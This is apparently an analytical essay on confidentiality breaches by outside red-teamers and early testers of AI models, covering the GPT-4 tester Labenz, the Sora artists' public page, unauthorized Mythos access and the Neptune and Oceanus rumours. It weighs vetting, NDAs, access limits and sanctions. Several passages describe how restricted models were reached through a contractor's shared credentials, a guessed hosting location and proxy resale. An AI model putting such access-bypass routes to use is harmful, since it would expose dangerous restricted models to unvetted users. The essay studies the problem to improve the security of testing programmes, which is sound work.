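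The board member Labenz reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, which he could hardly believe, as he had first got access as an ordinary customer more than two months earlier. A fellow red-teamer whom he had asked for advice told OpenAI's staff about the conversation. They invited him to a video call and removed him from the project for "talking to people outside of OpenAI". By his account, they also told the board member that he could not be trusted. She thanked him for his feedback, mentioned his "indiscretions" and said she would pursue the matter inside the company.

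His friends learned that the model existed and what he, as a heavy user, thought of its safety. He could not have told them the launch date, because OpenAI had not given it to the testers, and he does not describe sharing prompts or access. His conversation with the board member is harder to call a leak, because her job was to oversee OpenAI. He does not mention an NDA in his account of the removal, so it is unclear which promise, if any, he had broken.

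OpenAI had a reasonable case for ending his access. AI safety is a small field where people move between rival companies, and a developer cannot let each tester choose which friends to tell. But if staff did tell the board member not to trust him, they went beyond protecting a secret and made her less likely to take his warning seriously.

All of this comes from Labenz, who published it a year later, when the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive had made the story newsworthy. The staff on the call might remember it differently or have had other reasons for removing Labenz. Still, several things make him a credible witness. He supported GPT-4's launch, and after his removal he considered going to the press or a member of Congress but decided against it. He also praises OpenAI's later safety work at length in the same essay, so the essay does not read like revenge.

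### The Sora artists

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, posted an open letter on Hugging Face, along with a page where anyone could use the tool. Visitors could make clips of up to ten seconds and soon began sharing them. OpenAI shut the page down the same day. The artists had exposed access to the model but not its code or weights, the numbers that a model learns in training (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). Someone with the weights could have run a private copy that OpenAI could not switch off.

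The artists complained mainly about pay and control. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), they objected that hundreds of people were testing the product, finding errors and giving feedback without fair pay. The main reward was a chance to compete to have a film shown. They also objected that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before an artist published it. They concluded that OpenAI was using them for publicity, which they called "art washing". They did not object to AI art, and their letter recommended several open-source video generators.

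OpenAI rejected the accusations, saying that participation was voluntary, that nobody had to use the tool or give feedback, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events. It asked the artists only to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development. This response addresses any suggestion that OpenAI had forced the artists to work, but not the complaint about pay, because volunteers can still do valuable work. OpenAI itself credited the artists with helping it choose features and safeguards.

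The leak also revealed a little about OpenAI's plans. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found signs of several versions of Sora and references to features that OpenAI had not announced. He concluded that the public was probably using a faster version called "turbo". The artists did not present any of this as part of their protest, so they may not have known it was there.

The artists opened Sora to the public only 13 days before OpenAI released it on 9 December. The early access still mattered because the safeguards were unfinished, and someone might have made a video that the final product would block. The group described itself as "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners". OpenAI's contracted red-team campaign was running at the same time, but neither report establishes that anyone from it took part. The case is therefore similar to a breach by a contracted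 red-teamer but not a confirmed example of one. It is still the best evidence of what can happen when outside testers feel exploited.

### The forum that got into Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing to let them repair their own systems first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement.

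A member of a forum that collects information about unreleased AI models worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly used this person's credentials and worked out where Anthropic hosted the model partly from information exposed in a data breach at Mercor, which also recruits red-teamers. Even with perfect screening of the worker, the breach at Mercor could still have exposed Anthropic.

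The breach became public because a member of the group talked to a journalist and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, which quotes Bloomberg's report, identifies this source as the contractor's worker. If that is right, the main witness also had the most to lose, and so had a good reason to make the breach sound harmless.

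The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. That is believable, since people planning to attack a bank would be unlikely to demonstrate their access to the press. But SiliconANGLE adds that the group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection, which is a less innocent reason than lack of interest. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

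Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the worker's role or the group's motive. The demonstration makes the access fairly certain, but the explanation of how the group got in depends much more on one anonymous person.

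Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the hacking cases involved Mythos. The only misuse case involving a model of the Mythos or Fable class was distillation, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train another model. This fits the group's claim that it did no harm, but the report is a selection of notable cases and could not include misuse that Anthropic had failed to notice.

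The leak of Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have come through an evaluation contractor. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes it to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. That seems a better explanation than the number of people with access. David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, thought a leak was bound to happen and estimated that thousands of people had access through the companies in Project Glasswing, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More users do create more chances for a leak, but a smaller Glasswing might not have prevented this one.

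None of these accounts describes the worker's duties or contract, so the person may have been an employee or a freelancer, and may never have attacked a model. The case is still the closest comparison to a breach by a paid tester, because a red-teamer working through a staffing firm or an evaluator organisation could have held the same credentials.

### Neptune and its red-teamers

The reports about Claude Neptune come from TestingCatalog, a website that looks for signs of unreleased AI products. In May 2025, it reported that Anthropic was testing a model with that codename and that red-teamers would try to get past its Constitutional Classifiers until 18 May (TestingCatalog, 2025). The site attributed the discovery to logs in Anthropic's workbench, a tool for software developers. A tester might have passed those logs on, but so might anyone else who could see them.

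TestingCatalog correctly reported the campaign but may have been wrong about the model. It had suggested that Neptune was probably a more capable or sensitive system. Anthropic's classifier bounty, announced on 14 May, was due to end on the same date as the reported Neptune testing, but it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model already on sale. The matching dates and target suggest that Neptune was a name for the bounty's test system. If so, the leak revealed a test of some filters about a day early, but no new model.

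TestingCatalog's later, undated article *Claude Neptune v3 shows major math gains in red team testing* contains material that is harder to explain without a tester as the source. It quotes guidance that Anthropic had supposedly given its red-teamers, offering them free use of a model name with the same configuration and classifiers as Claude Opus 4. It also reports testers' opinions that the model was unusually good at mathematics.

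If the quotation is real, someone in a restricted programme probably passed on confidential instructions. The quotation is plausible, since Anthropic had replaced its bounty testers' credits with access to one designated model. However, the article names no tester and contains no reply from Anthropic, so it does not establish who passed on the instructions or whether that person had promised confidentiality. The quoted sentence would also be little help to an attacker, because it does not describe a weakness.

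The mathematical claim is even weaker. The article's one example asks how many different eight-digit numbers can be formed by arranging 2, 0, 1, 9, 20 and 19, without starting with a zero. A simple count gives 600 arrangements, which is too high because a 2 followed by a 0 looks the same as 20, and a 1 followed by a 9 looks the same as 19. The correct answer is 498. The choice of numbers suggests that somebody wrote the puzzle for a contest in 2019, so the answer could have been in the model's training data. Readers had little reason to take the leak as news of a breakthrough.

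### The Oceanus rumours

On 3 June 2026 the name claude-oceanus-v1-p appeared in the Claude Console, the site where customers manage their use of Anthropic's models. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that red-teamers got access at about the same time. By 5 June, people on X were posting pictures and three-dimensional scenes that they attributed to Oceanus. One post announced an exclusive, and others promised more soon or credited the people who had supplied the material. Status is a likely motive, since being first earns attention in these circles. Nobody can prove from a picture alone which model made it, and TestingCatalog acknowledged that nobody had independently confirmed the results.

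Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (2026) alleged a more serious breach, in which an unidentified person resold access to the model within hours of red-teamers getting it. The person supposedly used a Chinese proxy service, which passes customers' requests to a model they could not otherwise reach. Access was priced at $16 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. Anthropic then reportedly suspended access for the wider group of red-teamers while it investigated.

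Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it has described proxy services that resell access there. But a dishonest service could send its customers' requests to a cheaper model and charge extra for the Claude name. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* mentions this substitution as a risk of using proxies. It also found no public statement from Anthropic confirming the resale or the suspension.

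The case is therefore unconfirmed. Even if the sale took place, the seller could have been a red-teamer, someone who had stolen a red-teamer's key, or someone with access for another purpose. Oceanus may have been a test version of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched later in June, but that is a guess based on the timing.

### What might have prevented them

| Case | Better vetting | Stricter NDA | Narrower access | A channel for complaints |
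|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labenz | Unlikely | Might have stopped him consulting friends | Little effect on his concern | Probably |
| Sora | Unlikely | Unlikely | Would have limited the damage | Possibly, if OpenAI had also changed its terms |
| Neptune, May 2025 | No effect if the name came from visible logs | No effect if the name came from visible logs | Hiding names in the logs would probably have worked | No known complaint |
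| Neptune v3 | Unlikely | Might have deterred a nervous tester | Limited, since testers need instructions | No known complaint |
| Mythos | A small chance | Unlikely | Probably | No known complaint |
| Oceanus resale, if real | Might have deterred a seller | Unlikely | Limits on use would have made resale less profitable | No known complaint |

Vetting would have helped least because most of these people had nothing obvious to hide. A criminal-record check would not reveal that an artist will resent her pay six months later, or that an evaluator looks for unreleased models in his spare time. Anthropic could ask evaluators whether they belong to forums that look for such models, which might deter careless applicants, though a determined one could lie.

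Someone with a good record of finding flaws may still be dishonest. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from companies and extort them. This person claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two of the victims. Platforms that judge hackers mainly by their valid reports would have counted those payments in this person's favour.

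Stricter NDAs have a similar weakness. OpenAI had already asked the Sora artists for confidentiality, and the worker in the Mythos case must have known that sharing a login with a forum was forbidden. A harsher contract deters such people only if they expect to be caught. It would have most affected someone conscientious like Labenz, who might then have kept his doubts to himself. OpenAI would have done better to tell testers in writing that they could take a safety concern to the board. Labenz could then have gone to the board without first asking friends outside the company whom to approach.

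Access controls look most useful against the Mythos group. The reports suggest that the group guessed the model's location and opened it with a contractor's credentials, so Anthropic or its vendor had apparently not restricted the contractor to assigned models. With that restriction, guessing the location would not have given the group access. In the Sora case, a low limit on requests per account would have stalled the public page within minutes. The artists could still have protested, but far fewer strangers would have used the model.

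But narrower access makes testing less thorough. A red-teamer who can make only 20 videos a day will miss attacks that take hundreds of attempts, and Sora's testers found some of their best methods by trying many variations. A developer that monitored for unusual use could set a higher limit and still catch a public giveaway quickly. It would be less likely to catch a small group that behaved like ordinary testers, as the Mythos group reportedly tried to do.

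OpenAI would have needed little effort to handle Labenz's concerns through a complaints channel, since he wanted answers to two questions about its plans. Even a confidential reply from a senior person saying the board would review the launch might have satisfied him. OpenAI could also give individual testers the right Transluce obtained to appeal to a board committee.

The Sora artists needed a contact for complaints who had the power to change the programme, because a sympathetic reply would not have paid them or let them publish their videos freely. Paying 300 artists $100 an hour for ten hours each would have cost $300,000, a small sum for a company then valued at $157 billion and probably a smaller loss than the staff time and embarrassment caused by the leak. Some of the artists might still have objected to the approval rule, but OpenAI could have relaxed it and lost only some control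 over its publicity.

### The sanctions that developers used

OpenAI punished Labenz by removing him from the project after he had already done two months of testing, so he lost little access and OpenAI lost little work. OpenAI's Greg Brockman still messaged him the following year, after Labenz had pointed out weaknesses in a newly launched model. The removal may have a greater effect on other testers. Labenz lost his place because he confided in a colleague, so anyone who knows the story has a reason not to discuss doubts with another red-teamer.

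OpenAI temporarily paused access after the Sora leak, and The Decoder reported that the pause apparently applied to everyone in the early-access programme. Anthropic's reported suspension of Oceanus testing would have been a similar step. Suspending everyone is sensible for a few hours, while staff find out whose credentials are in use. A longer suspension punishes testers who did nothing wrong, especially bounty hunters, who cannot earn anything until they regain access. Individual logins would let the developer restore innocent testers' access sooner.

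None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit against a tester. A developer might not sue because it doesn't know who leaked the information, because a freelancer may have too little money to pay damages, or because a trial could draw more attention to the leak. Suing unpaid artists would also have supported their description of OpenAI as a corporate overlord. Testers still have reason to take their NDAs seriously, since developers may have settled some disputes privately or sent legal threats that the recipients didn't disclose.

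A developer can also impose a less visible sanction by no longer inviting a tester back. She may never learn whether it suspected her of a leak or just needed a different skill. This possibility gives freelancers a strong reason to be careful, but it leaves a wrongly suspected tester no way to defend herself. Wrongful suspicion is a particular danger with leaks like Neptune, where a name in a log could easily look like a tester's indiscretion.

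### Why the cases give no breach rate

A breach rate cannot be calculated because neither the number of testers who broke confidentiality nor the number who had something confidential to reveal is public. Developers sometimes give the size of one campaign, such as the 183 people active in Anthropic's first closed bounty, but they do not publish a total across campaigns. Adding the campaign figures together would also double-count people who tested several models.

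The number of participants is uncertain even for a single campaign. OpenAI reported engaging more than 50 experts for GPT-4, while Labenz remembered about 30 participants in the project he joined. One breach would be a rate of at most 2% on OpenAI's figure or about 3% on his. Both rates would be misleading as estimates for red-teamers in general, since the GPT-4 campaign is discussed here only because a participant told his story. Campaigns in which everyone kept quiet would lower the average, but most of them are unknown to the public.

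The number of breaches is even less certain. OpenAI learned about Labenz from a fellow tester, the Sora artists announced themselves, and the press heard about Mythos from a member of the group. In each case, someone involved chose to talk. A tester who quietly describes a model to a friend at a rival company, or sells a jailbreak to a single buyer, has no reason to reveal it. The Mythos group had reportedly used the model for two weeks before Bloomberg's story, and a group that never contacted a journalist might have kept using it much longer.

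Unreported breaches could make any estimate far too low. Suppose that developers have engaged 2,000 outside testers and that two are publicly known to have broken confidentiality. The apparent rate is 0.1%. If only one breach in 20 becomes public, there were 40 breaches and the rate is 2%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which rate is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either.

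Breaches by red-teamers can also be overcounted. Model names appear in consoles, logs and software that many people can inspect, yet people who follow AI rumours tend to attribute any early glimpse of a model to red-teamers. Developers sometimes expose information by accident too. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Fortune first revealed the existence of Mythos after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. Counting every leaked codename as a tester's breach would make red-teamers look less trustworthy than they are.

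A count of breaches would also need a rule about how serious a disclosure must be to include. One GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News how many versions they had tried, a detail that was probably confidential on a strict reading of terms like those OpenAI has published. Nobody seems to have treated the interview as a leak, and it did no obvious harm. If such conversations count, breaches may be common and mostly trivial. The public record contains no confirmed case of a contracted individual red-teamer sharing access or a working jailbreak, but these more serious breaches could be either rare or well hidden.
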